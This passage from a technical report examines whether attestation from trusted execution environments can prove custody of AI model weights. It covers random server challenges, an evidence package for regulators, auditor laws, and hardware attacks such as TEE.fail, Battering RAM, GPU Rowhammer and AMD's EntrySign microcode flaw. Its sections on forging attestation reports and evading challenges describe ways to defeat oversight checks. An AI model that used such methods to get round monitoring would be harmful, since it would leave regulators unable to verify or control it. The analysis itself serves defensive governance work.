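The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core server, mainly because an enclave takes its cores from a larger rented machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The researchers' figure of 21.7 times is the ratio for the ordinary server. The researchers expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. This may be too pessimistic for large models, since NVIDIA measured losses of a few per cent on its own hardware.

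The researchers quantized the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The first-stage report proves that the measured program made the quantized model from the larger one, so the provider can argue that an audit of the quantized model is a fair approximation of an audit of the larger one. The report doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The quantized model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the model on the GPU, which the researchers attribute to lower precision and a shorter prompt limit.

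### What carries over to custody

A custody scheme could reuse the public software image, the key pair tied to the report, the logged hashes and the check that stops the program if the weights don't match, all without changes. The report attached to each answer would let customers link the published hash to the model they use.

The protocol was meant to protect the weights from the auditor and the host, but it does not keep them from their provider. The provider has a readable copy before the first stage and can decrypt the quantized model that comes back, because it chose the key. To control custody of the weights, the program would have to encrypt the quantized model with a key held by a key broker. The preparation stage would then provide a useful record of where each derived copy came from.

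Custody of the weights can end at any moment, so attestation reports have to be produced repeatedly. This differs from a benchmark result, which needs proving only once because a file's past score doesn't change.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running each step on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. They point out that this makes the result more credible but the data less safe, since one broken TEE is enough to leak it. For custody, the extra evidence isn't worth the risk, because putting the weights on a second manufacturer's hardware gives thieves another place to attack.

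### Challenging servers at random

An outsider that doesn't want to rely on the developer's own reports can send challenges itself. Suppose the developer declares 10,000 servers, and 100 of them (1%) are running without protection. A challenge to a randomly chosen server misses those 100 with probability 0.99, and 300 independent challenges all miss them with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

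1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 challenges would do equally well if 1,000 of 100,000 servers were unprotected. The share of unprotected servers matters a great deal.

| Share of servers unprotected | Chance that 300 challenges catch one | Challenges needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 3% | More than the whole fleet |

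The last row is the problem case, because a single unprotected server with a full set of weights makes the custody claim false. The figures assume that the outsider may pick the same server twice, whereas challenging each of the 10,000 servers once would certainly reach the bad one. Attestation takes only seconds, so an outsider with automatic access might as well challenge every server. Sampling makes more sense when each challenge takes someone's time, such as when an inspector has to visit the rack.

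The calculation also assumes that the developer can't prepare for the challenges, so the outsider has to choose the servers and times without warning. Each report has to include an identifier for the chip, or a protected server could answer for an unprotected one. A server that doesn't answer has to count as a failure until somebody explains it, because otherwise the developer could claim that every unprotected server was down for maintenance. Cheating only part of the time is harder to catch. If 1% of servers run unprotected for a tenth of the time, each challenge has a 0.1% chance of finding an unprotected server, and 300 challenges catch the developer only 26% of the time.

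This applies only to the servers on the list. If the developer also keeps the weights on 100 servers that it never declared, no challenge will reach them, whether the outsider sends 300 or 300,000. Finding undeclared machines requires other evidence, such as cloud providers' billing records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these records usable today but notes that they don't cover a company's own data centres.

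### An evidence package for a regulator

To judge a custody claim, a regulator would need at least five things from the developer.

| Part of the package | Contents | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every machine that may hold readable weights, with chip identifiers, location and dates of use | Whether each machine that received a key is listed |
| Attestation reports | Logged reports from processors and accelerators, with the certificates valid at the time | Whether every listed machine reported on schedule |
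| Key policy log | Every version of the release policy and every use of the wrapping key | Whether each key release matches a valid report |
| Build records | Source version, review and hash for each approved program, plus the hash of each weight file | Whether the hashes in the reports belong to reviewed software |
| Challenge rights | Permission to challenge any listed machine without notice, with a deadline for the answer | Whether the machines are in the state that the logged reports indicate |

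These records are much more useful when checked against each other. Suppose the key policy log shows that the broker released the key to chip 4417 at 14:02 on 3 June. The regulator looks for chip 4417 in the inventory, then for a report from that chip just before 14:02. It then looks up the program's hash in the build records and confirms that the policy in force that day allowed that program. If any of these entries is missing, the regulator can ask the developer about that specific gap.

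The inventory is the weakest part because the developer writes it. A regulator could require a senior manager to sign a statement that it is complete. The signature wouldn't reveal a hidden server, but it would make the manager answerable for leaving one out. The inventory should stay confidential because a list of every machine holding the weights would help thieves. The public could still see the log of hashes and the verifier's results.

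It matters who signs the build records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that automatically produces signed records of how a model was trained, so that a verifier can hash a file and compare it with the record. In the prototype, the platform signs all records with a single key. If the developer ran such a platform, the developer would be signing records about its own work and could falsify them.

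If the developer won't disclose its source code even to a regulator, Imamura's design, which assumes that the developer may be dishonest, offers a partial substitute for review. The developer gives its private source to a public build program in a TEE, which signs a report linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. A public audit program in another TEE runs automatic checks on the same source and signs a report with the results. If both reports contain the same source hash, and the measurement reported by a live server matches the one in the build report, the verifier knows, without ever seeing the source, that the server's program was built from source that got those results.

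This is promising, but so far Imamura has demonstrated only the audit half, by running Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security faults, in an Intel SGX enclave. Such a scan would probably miss a cleverly hidden way to export weights. Imamura also notes that testing a program with random input shows only that nothing failed during the test, and that a malicious build tool would defeat the scheme. For now, a regulator should treat such results as an addition to human review.

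### Who could receive the package

California has gone furthest in deciding who may audit AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. However, a company sued over harm caused by its model can cite an audit, which SB 813 treats as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

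A registered auditor could receive the whole package. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so others could re-examine the evidence years later. However, the law covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of weight custody would qualify if, for example, the developer had promised to maintain that custody in the safety framework that an earlier state law, SB 53, requires of some frontier developers.

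The system is not yet in operation. According to CalMatters, the law gave the state until January 2029 to open the registry and bars unregistered auditors from that date. An executive order of 18 September brought the opening forward to 2027, though Mondaq gives the deadline as both 1 May and 1 December. Mondaq's account of the laws doesn't mention attestation, but the state could ask for attestation evidence in the criteria for the voluntary credential, which are due by 1 May 2027.

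The same order set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies. Auditors embedded there would be the best people to hold challenge rights, because they could pick a machine without notice, watch the challenge arrive and ask why a server they can see is missing from the inventory.

For Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, the logs would be more useful than the live challenges, because a server that passes a challenge in December may have been unprotected in June.

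At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who could in principle receive the package. But the accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* it sets no common auditor or testing method. The four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* mention neither attestation nor the protection of weights. They mostly concern how models behave, including whether the models break into other systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include attestation.

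Foreign governments have no formal role in any of these arrangements, and the package would probably convince them least. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that fifteen had commercial technology in production, but that none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it runs.

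## Physical and side-channel attacks on the hardware

Every check in an evidence package ultimately relies on a signature from a chip, so the package is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its secrets. Researchers have extracted such secrets several times in recent years, in some cases with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Stolen secrets and forged evidence

An attack on a TEE can damage a custody claim in two ways.

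An attacker may read something inside the TEE, such as a prompt, the weights or a decryption key. The attestation reports stay accurate, because a genuine machine is still running the approved program. But if a technician reads the data key from one server's memory, copies the encrypted weights and decrypts them at home, the custody claim is false.

The attacker may instead forge the evidence that a TEE is in use. Someone who holds a server's signing key can write a report with the hash e973, a debug flag of 0 and the nonce the auditor just sent, and sign it on an ordinary computer. This report would pass all seven of the auditor's checks. A key broker would also accept it and send the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

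An attack that reads memory can let the attacker forge attestation reports if the signing key passes through that memory. On Intel servers it does, because the enclaves that sign quotes run on the main processor. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor inside the chip, so an attacker reading main memory should get less useful information.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts the data a TEE writes to the server's memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot, where it can record or alter the traffic.

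*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone observing the memory bus could learn a program's pattern of memory accesses, because the processor does not encrypt the addresses. Later researchers cite the paper as putting the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs could therefore argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try the attack.

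Two attacks that researchers disclosed in autumn 2025 undermined that argument. Both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one.

WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attacker needs physical access to the server and a device that costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The attack takes under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum. The researchers extracted a key that signs SGX quotes, and Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They joined one network's test system with a forged report and received a secret meant only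 for attested machines.

Battering RAM alters memory traffic with a device that redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The device behaves normally until the attacker switches it on. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built it, and KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack compromised both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and that it affects all systems with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek noted that the same group had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment.

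### Why the encryption leaks

Battering RAM and the later TEE.fail attack both exploit deterministic memory encryption, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a major cause of both. Under a given key, this encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value recurs at that address.

Suppose a payroll program writes either "approved" or "rejected" to the same memory location for each employee in turn. An observer who knows that the first employee was approved can work out all the other decisions by comparing ciphertexts. This kind of leak is called a ciphertext side channel. Cryptographic software is exposed to it because it often handles a secret key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

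Intel's older SGX, for consumer PCs, resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large models need the higher limit, since a 500-gigabyte weight file is about a thousand times larger than the old protected memory.

### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail, which extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in a conference poster, *TEE.fail*, that they built their recording device for under $1,000, less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a data centre's operator already has but an outside thief would have to get.

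The researchers tested a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and AMD's Zen 5. On the Intel machine they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs the server's quotes. The machine's status was UpToDate, Intel's label for a server with all current security updates. With the extracted key, they could certify their own signing keys, generated outside any Quoting Enclave, and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report. A verifier would find a genuine Intel certificate and a current firmware level, so it would have no reason to reject the report.

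The researchers then passed NVIDIA's attestation as well. They targeted dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX confidential VMs. They presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer, and the system accepted it as local. Two applications, a notebook tool and a front end for a language model, ran with no TEE protection while all the attestation checks succeeded. The researchers did not have to break a GPU, because once the VM's own report is forged, nothing reliable links the GPU to the VM. A host that presented a forged VM report and a borrowed GPU report to a key broker could obtain the key to a model's weights.

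The researchers also showed that better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough. Secret Network is a blockchain whose computers share one master key inside SGX enclaves. The researchers read one computer's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any report. A program that loads a model holds similar secrets, including the temporary private key it uses to receive the data key from the broker. The poster does not describe an attack on such a program, but one would require the same access and equipment.

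On AMD, the result was narrower. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from seeing a VM's encrypted memory but does not stop an attacker from reading it on the memory bus. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential VM. These were application keys rather than attestation keys. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but the TEE.fail poster reports this only for Intel.

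| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical; DDR4 server | Under $1,000 | Key that signs SGX quotes, and so forged quotes | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical; DDR4 server | Under 50 euros | Access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP also compromised | Intel: out of scope, but a newer memory mode helps |
| TEE.fail on Intel | Physical, plus control of the operating system; DDR5 server | Under $1,000 | Certification key, and so forged SGX and TDX quotes; an application's private key | Intel: out of scope |
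| TEE.fail on AMD | Physical; DDR5 server | Under $1,000 | An application's signing keys | AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |

### Reading the weights themselves

A thief with a recording device would probably go after keys instead of trying to copy the weights off the bus. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and one block holds eight weights at 16 bits each. The number of possible combinations has 39 digits, so nobody could build a table matching every ciphertext to its contents. Intel describes the recording attacks as working on "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. The TEE.fail device also saw only one of the server's sixteen memory channels. A data key, by contrast, is a few dozen bytes long and unlocks the whole file. (Battering RAM is an exception, because it gave its makers arbitrary read access to SGX memory on older servers.)

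Weights can still leak indirectly, through values computed from them. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. The attacker must be able to observe encrypted memory, so this kind of leak mainly threatens models that run on a CPU. An H100 keeps its working data unencrypted inside the chip package, where a device on the server's memory slots cannot record it.

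Simpler models are easier to steal through side channels. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack that steals decision trees from SGX and SEV this way. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, so the path it takes reveals something about the model. A language model's path reveals much less because it carries out nearly the same sequence of operations for every input.

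### Breaks that need only software

Attacks that use a recording device require access to the server room, but others need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such software attack, which extracts the root seed for the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), the key that signs attestation reports on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

AMD ties each signing key to the chip's firmware version, but someone with the root seed could compute the key for any version, including the newest. The verifier would then receive apparent proof of current firmware from a chip that might be running anything, and updating the chip would not restore trust in it. TEE.fail did not achieve this kind of forgery on AMD hardware.

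The paper also cites StackWarp, which attacks the integrity of SEV-SNP through the processor's handling of a program's stack, and Fabricked, which misconfigures the connections between the parts of an AMD chip. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes two 2024 attacks on Intel's TDX, Heckler and TDXdown, and a weakness that Google found in early 2025 in how AMD's processors check signed updates.

These attacks need only software, so more people could use them to defeat the hardware that protects model weights. An intruder who has taken over a host remotely cannot install an interposer but could run the attack as a program.

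### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs

Rowhammer is a different kind of attack on GPUs. A program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary code on the GPU. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration on NVIDIA's chips, and its bit flips could do little more than make a victim's AI model less accurate.

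Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used the same flaw to steal data. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program may use, and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, they leaked cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They then took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which host memory a device can reach, turned on. They assumed that error correction was off, which they found to be the default on cards from two cloud providers. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took control of a host, but only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reported that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 consumer card.

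NVIDIA's main recommended defence was to turn on error correction, which repairs one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detects two. Earlier attacks caused too few flips to get past it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer. In tests on an A6000 with error correction on, it caused 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, and one that the GPU missed because it wrongly treated it as repaired. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack, as was the undetected one. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes. The detected errors were useful because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it shut the program down, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The undetected error worked even with the IOMMU on.

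None of these attacks compromised a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. GPUThor flipped bits on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on the A10, L4, L40 or A30. Of the cards tested, only the A30 has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type that the H100 uses. GPUThor did not test an H100.

TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* relayed a report that the attack can still work on NVIDIA's A100 server GPU. The GPUThor paper claims only that a triple bit flip would get past error correction on the A100 and later server GPUs, because they use the same class of error correction. Nobody has yet produced a triple flip on one of these chips. NVIDIA's security notice, as GPUBreach describes it, suggests that the Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected, so the lack of a demonstration is only moderately reassuring.

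If an attacker flipped the right bits on an H100, encryption would not protect the weights, because the H100 protects its memory with access control alone. The attacker would first need to run code on that GPU. In the confidential set-ups that Gu and colleagues examined, each GPU belongs to one VM, so other tenants cannot run code on it. The attack is more likely to come from unreviewed code inside the VM, such as a large inference engine confined behind a small reviewed program. In principle, that engine could use Rowhammer to escape its confinement.

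### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD classify the bus attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent, though they do not dispute the results. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection" and does not protect against an attacker with physical access who alters or replays data. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, which lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

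The exclusion follows from how the companies designed the protection. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first published by Intel in 2021) explains that SGX relies on encryption only for data that leaves the processor. Access controls keep programs apart inside the processor. Weaker memory encryption therefore gives a hacker on the host no new way in and allows much more protected memory.

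It is also a reasonable trade-off for a company that rents cloud servers. Such a customer mainly fears a curious administrator or an intruder in the provider's software. The provider guards its buildings, and a technician caught opening servers would probably lose their job. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs are designed for data centres and depend on the operator for physical security.

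Excluding physical attacks from the threat model leaves a cloud customer with a small remaining risk. A regulator checking on a developer can't accept that exclusion, because the developer is its main suspect and the hardware would not be designed to stop the developer's physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data, but a developer with its own data centre both runs the chip and controls the data. Its staff can open any server for as long as they like, and the guards work for the same company.

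Forgery becomes useful to a dishonest developer when an outsider demands reports from every declared machine, or when an independent custodian holds the decryption key. Each quote carries a certificate for one chip, so a stolen key can forge quotes only for that chip. To run 100 declared servers unprotected, the developer would need the keys from 100 chips. If extracting each key took 45 minutes, as in WireTap, one technician could finish in 75 hours, or about two working weeks. After that, no number of random challenges from the outsider would reveal the forgery.

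The exclusion also matters to a developer that installs its model on a customer's servers, because the customer has physical possession of the machines and may want to copy the weights. A forged attestation report could meet the software and hardware conditions in a Weight Custody Manifest, and the broker would release the key as designed.

### Guards, patches and better memory protection

Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. *TEE Anchor* notes that a closely guarded data centre resists these attacks better, because someone has to install the interposer by hand. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, several blockchain projects began checking that a chip is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only chips on an approved list. These measures work well against a thief, but they help against a dishonest developer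 only if someone else controls physical access to the hardware.

Manufacturers can fix many software attacks by releasing new firmware, and verifiers can refuse any machine that reports an older version. Even after a patch, verifiers must stop trusting any signing key that an attacker already has, and if the attacker has a chip's root seed, verifiers must stop trusting the chip. No patch is available for the bus attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot use microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, to change the memory encryption engine.

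Newer processors have partial defences. The fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores offer a mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. Because the checks only detect altered data, they cannot detect a passive device like the one in TEE.fail.

A full remedy would be to encrypt server memory so that the same data gives a different result on every write, as SGX did on consumer PCs. *TEE Anchor* notes that this requires a new encryption engine inside the processor. Chuang and colleagues call for further research on how to do this at the scale of server memory, and expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

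## Chip vendors, cloud operators and governments as trusted parties

An outsider who accepts attestation relies less on the developer's word, but has to rely on the chip vendor, the data centre operator, and any government that can give either of them orders. The vendor can forge attestation reports more easily than a technician can, because it can certify as many keys as it likes, while the technician has to open servers and extract keys one chip at a time. Relying on these parties helps only if they have less reason than the developer to mislead the outsider, and some of them supply, host or invest in the developer.

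### What a chip vendor could do alone

In theory, users of a TEE have to trust only the processor's manufacturer, according to heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. The manufacturer may do five different jobs, and a dishonest manufacturer could abuse each of them.

| Vendor's job | Possible abuse | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying device keys | Certify a key that sits on an ordinary computer | Someone who compares the certificates with real chips |
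| Signing firmware | Sign a version that copies out secrets | Researchers, if they can read the firmware |
| Publishing reference values | List that version's hash as good | Anyone who keeps old copies of the list |
| Revoking certificates | Leave a stolen key valid, or revoke the chips of a company it wants to harm | Whoever found the theft, or the harmed company |
| Running a verification service | Return "passed" for a machine that failed | Anyone who repeats the check |

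NVIDIA does all five for its data-centre GPUs, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware it signs. Gu and colleagues report that some boards also have a controller from another company, Microchip, that authenticates the GPU's earliest firmware. This makes it harder for a third party to install altered firmware, but the controller does not assess what NVIDIA's firmware does.

NVIDIA does the last three jobs in the table through online services. One of them distributes the reference values, which NVIDIA signs and hosts. Anyone can query it, according to an IETF wiki page, and its lists cover drivers and firmware for GPUs as well as firmware for network cards and switches. An auditor who downloaded the lists every day would have a record of every change. To use a false value without it appearing in that record, NVIDIA would have to send it only to its target.

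A second service reports revoked certificates. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), checks GPUs' attestation reports. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in an attested enclave in the cloud. That should stop the cloud host from tampering with the result, but NVIDIA still decides what the program in the enclave does.

NRAS also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks. NVIDIA says it deletes this data when it no longer needs it to run, secure and troubleshoot the service. If NRAS checked 10,000 GPUs once a day, NVIDIA would receive 10,000 records a day showing which chips were active and on which networks. Because the developer did not write these records, a regulator could use them to check the developer's inventory, but they would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

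Intel has a similar range of roles. It certifies the keys, signs the TDX Module and the Quoting Enclave, publishes the revocation lists, and sells a verification service called Intel Trust Authority. In its documentation on GPU attestation, Intel describes its service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers, one for the processor and one for the GPU. They are independent of each other, but each company verifies its own product.

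A vendor can also mislead an outsider by being slow to revoke trust in flawed chips. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study listed in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, found that vulnerable Intel machines still had a trusted attestation status months after their flaws were disclosed. Revoking a widely used chip harms every honest customer who owns one, so a vendor has commercial reasons to wait.

Deliberate collusion with a developer would be much riskier for a vendor. Thousands of customers depend on its signatures, and it could lose their trust over one proven forgery. However, a few AI developers now account for very large orders, and the financial ties go beyond sales. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares if the two companies met certain targets. A regulator could not treat AMD as a disinterested party, although none of this suggests that it would forge a certificate.

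### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

Vendors also make mistakes, and an error in a vendor's root of trust can do as much damage as a forgery. In February 2025, Google's security team disclosed such an error in AMD's processors and later named it EntrySign.

The flaw concerned microcode, the low-level instructions a processor uses for its more complicated operations. AMD can patch microcode after selling a chip, and the chip should accept only patches that AMD has signed. Each patch comes with AMD's public key. The processor hashes that key to confirm it is AMD's, then uses the key to check the signature on a hash of the patch.

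For both hashes, AMD used a function called CMAC, which is meant for a different purpose. It lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody has altered a message. It works through the input in blocks of 16 bytes:

c_i = E_K(c_{i−1} ⊕ m_i)

Here m_i is the next block of input, c_{i−1} is the result so far, E_K is encryption with the secret key K, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. (The last block gets a small extra adjustment.) Anyone who knows K can change the earlier blocks at will and then repair the result by choosing the next block as

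m_i = D_K(c_i) ⊕ c_{i−1}

where c_i is the original value at that point, c_{i−1} is the new one, and D_K is decryption. Encrypting the combination gives back the original c_i, so the final output is the same as before. An ordinary cryptographic hash function has no secret key, and nobody can use its intermediate results to make a repair of this kind.

The check was therefore safe only while K stayed secret. Every processor needed the same K to check AMD's patches, so extracting it from one chip was enough to defeat the check on all the others that shared it. The key the researchers recovered from an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a public standard from NIST, the American standards agency, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. According to Google's write-up, quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in the security mailing list thread *Re*, the researchers could create new public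 keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches with the same signature as one AMD had signed.

An attacker needed administrator rights on the host, outside the confidential VM, which is the access held by the untrusted operator that SEV-SNP should keep out. As a demonstration, the researchers wrote a patch that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. They had the patch mark the number as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, but a real attacker would have left out that mark. A program loading a model's weights generates a temporary key pair to receive the decryption key. If it drew its random numbers only from the altered instruction, the host could work out the private key.

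The VM's launch measurement would not reveal any of this. The approved program would still have the expected hash and run on a genuine AMD chip, but the chip would no longer execute instructions as AMD designed it to.

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December. The two companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025, but it had already leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix in the notes for a motherboard update. Google withheld the technical details until 5 March to give users time to restore trust in their machines.

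AMD replaced CMAC with a custom secure hash function. It also updated its security processor so that the new check takes effect before the main processor cores can try to install a malicious patch. Installing the fix required updating each server's start-up firmware and rebooting it. A confidential VM can confirm the repair from its attestation report. According to AMD's bulletin, the security firmware level must be at least 24 on third-generation EPYC server chips (Milan) and 23 on the next generation (Genoa). A verifier that did not raise its minimum would continue to accept unrepaired machines.

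The bulletin first covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025. In a second bulletin, relayed in Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), AMD warned that malicious microcode could compromise the processor's most privileged operations as well as confidential VMs. According to Kollenda's conference talk *The Angry Path to Zen*, AMD has patched only some processors, and researchers still run their own microcode on unpatched ones.

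AMD and Google knew about a weakness for 131 days before outsiders relying on AMD's reports did. The delay was responsible, because publishing earlier would have helped attackers. But such delays mean that a vendor regularly knows of flaws that it, or a partner it told, could use to defeat its own evidence. Only AMD could repair this weakness, and the proof of the repair is a number in a report that AMD's own firmware produces.

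### What a cloud operator could do

A cloud operator can open the servers, controls the software that starts each VM, and passes the attestation evidence between the VM and the verifier. The hardware should keep the operator from reading the weights through software. The operator can still cut off a machine's network or refuse to start it, so NVIDIA lists availability among the things users still have to trust the operator for.

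Operators often supply parts of the evidence too. Many give each VM a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip that records what a computer loads at start-up. Unmitigated Risk points out that a virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the software that hosts it. If that software is part of the hypervisor, the operator can change the record. If the operator also checks the attestation reports, the customer must again trust the company that the TEE was meant to exclude.

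A separate cloud provider can be useful to an outsider who suspects the developer. If the developer rents its servers, its staff cannot install a recording device on a memory module without the provider's help, so the two companies would have to collude. The provider also has its own records of which machines it rented out.

In Amazon's Nitro design, the operator signs the attestation reports as well, so AWS could in principle sign a report for an enclave that never existed. The best public evidence about how AWS handles this power is a design review that it commissioned from the British security consultancy NCC Group. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, examined seven claims about the system's production machines:

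1. No AWS employee can log in to the underlying host.
2. No administrative interface can reach customers' content on the host.
3. No employee can reach customers' content on the host's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
4. No employee can read encrypted network traffic.
5. Using an administrative interface always requires authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs such use.
7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

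The reviewers concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims and found no gaps that would undermine them. They noted that the system lacks the emergency procedure that many companies keep so engineers can bypass protections during an outage. AWS announced that the review had "affirmed our claims".

Redford and Kuan's review of AWS's Nitro System relied mainly on interviews with the Nitro engineers and on AWS's documents, and included no hands-on testing. They read the internal documents on an AWS system without making copies. The review excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro hardware and physical security. They state that they cannot confirm that the information they received was accurate or that AWS built the system as designed. None of the seven claims concerns the key that signs the reports of Nitro Enclaves.

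These are normal limits for a design review, and the result is fairly good evidence that a single dishonest employee could not reach a customer's data. It is much weaker evidence that AWS as a company could not. Redford and Kuan argue partly that accessing customers' data would go against AWS's business interests, which is sensible but fails as an argument when the model on the machines is Amazon's own.

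### When one company has every role

Google designs TPUs, runs the cloud that hosts them, and trains the Gemini models that run on them. Suppose a regulator asks whether Gemini's weights stay in protected machines, and Google answers with attestation reports. The table shows who would vouch for each part of that answer, and who would do so if a developer rented NVIDIA GPUs from a separate cloud provider.

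| Question | Gemini on Google's TPUs | Rented NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the main processor genuine and in protected mode? | AMD, if Google uses AMD hosts | Intel or AMD |
| Is the accelerator genuine and in protected mode? | Google | NVIDIA |
| Has anyone tampered with the server? | Google | The cloud provider |
| Is the list of machines complete? | Google | The developer, with the provider's billing records as a check |

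When a developer rents its hardware, the evidence may depend on the honesty of four companies, at least three of which have some interest in being honest even if the developer lies. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, so it could pass AMD's attestation by running a genuine confidential VM next to an accelerator that exposes the weights.

Google has commissioned several outside reviews from NCC Group. The firm assessed Confidential Space in 2022, and in 2024 it spent 10 person-days reviewing how Google protects the encryption keys for a type of cloud disk. Since spring 2025, it has also reviewed selected aspects of Private AI Compute. Reviewers hired by the company under review usually see only what it agrees to show them. A regulator would learn more from the same reviewers if it chose the scope.

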